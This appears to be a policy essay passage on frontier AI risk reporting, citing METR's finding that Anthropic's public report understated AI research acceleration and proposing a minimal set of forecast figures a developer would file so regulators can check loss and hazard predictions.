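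METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports shows that a summary can be accurate but misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader could easily have taken the public wording to mean 1.3. KSL quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

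The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) had accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic first presented. Later tests and months of public use had persuaded it. A developer's conclusion can be right even when its figures don't support it, and a regulator that sees only the figures can't tell when this is the case.

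### The shortest set of figures that would make a forecast checkable

Outsiders can check a forecast in two ways. Before the run ends, they can see whether it follows from the data, and afterwards they can see whether it was right. A developer would need to file at least the following, before the run finishes:

1. The forecast final loss, with a 90% prediction interval and the date.
2. The evaluation text, or a sealed copy held by a third party, with the tokenizer and the average bytes per token on that text.
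3. The active parameters, the tokens and compute used so far and planned, and the full learning-rate schedule.
4. At least three held-out losses from the run, to three decimal places, including one from a decay branch, with a note of every restart and change of data.
5. The size, tokens and final loss of every small run trained for the forecast, including those left out of the fit.
6. Every earlier forecast and its outcome.
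7. For each hazard of concern, a predicted score on a named test, with the post-training compute, tools and inference budget it assumes.

The first six items cover loss, and a careful developer already records most of them. Only the seventh directly concerns danger. It is also the one a developer is most likely to get wrong, so the regulator would need to see the test results as well as the prediction.

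After the run, the developer would report the actual loss and scores, and the regulator would count how often they fell outside the forecast intervals. A well-calibrated 90% interval should miss about one time in ten. If three of a developer's first five forecasts missed, the regulator could stop relying on its intervals and test its models earlier, because well-calibrated intervals would miss that often less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent.
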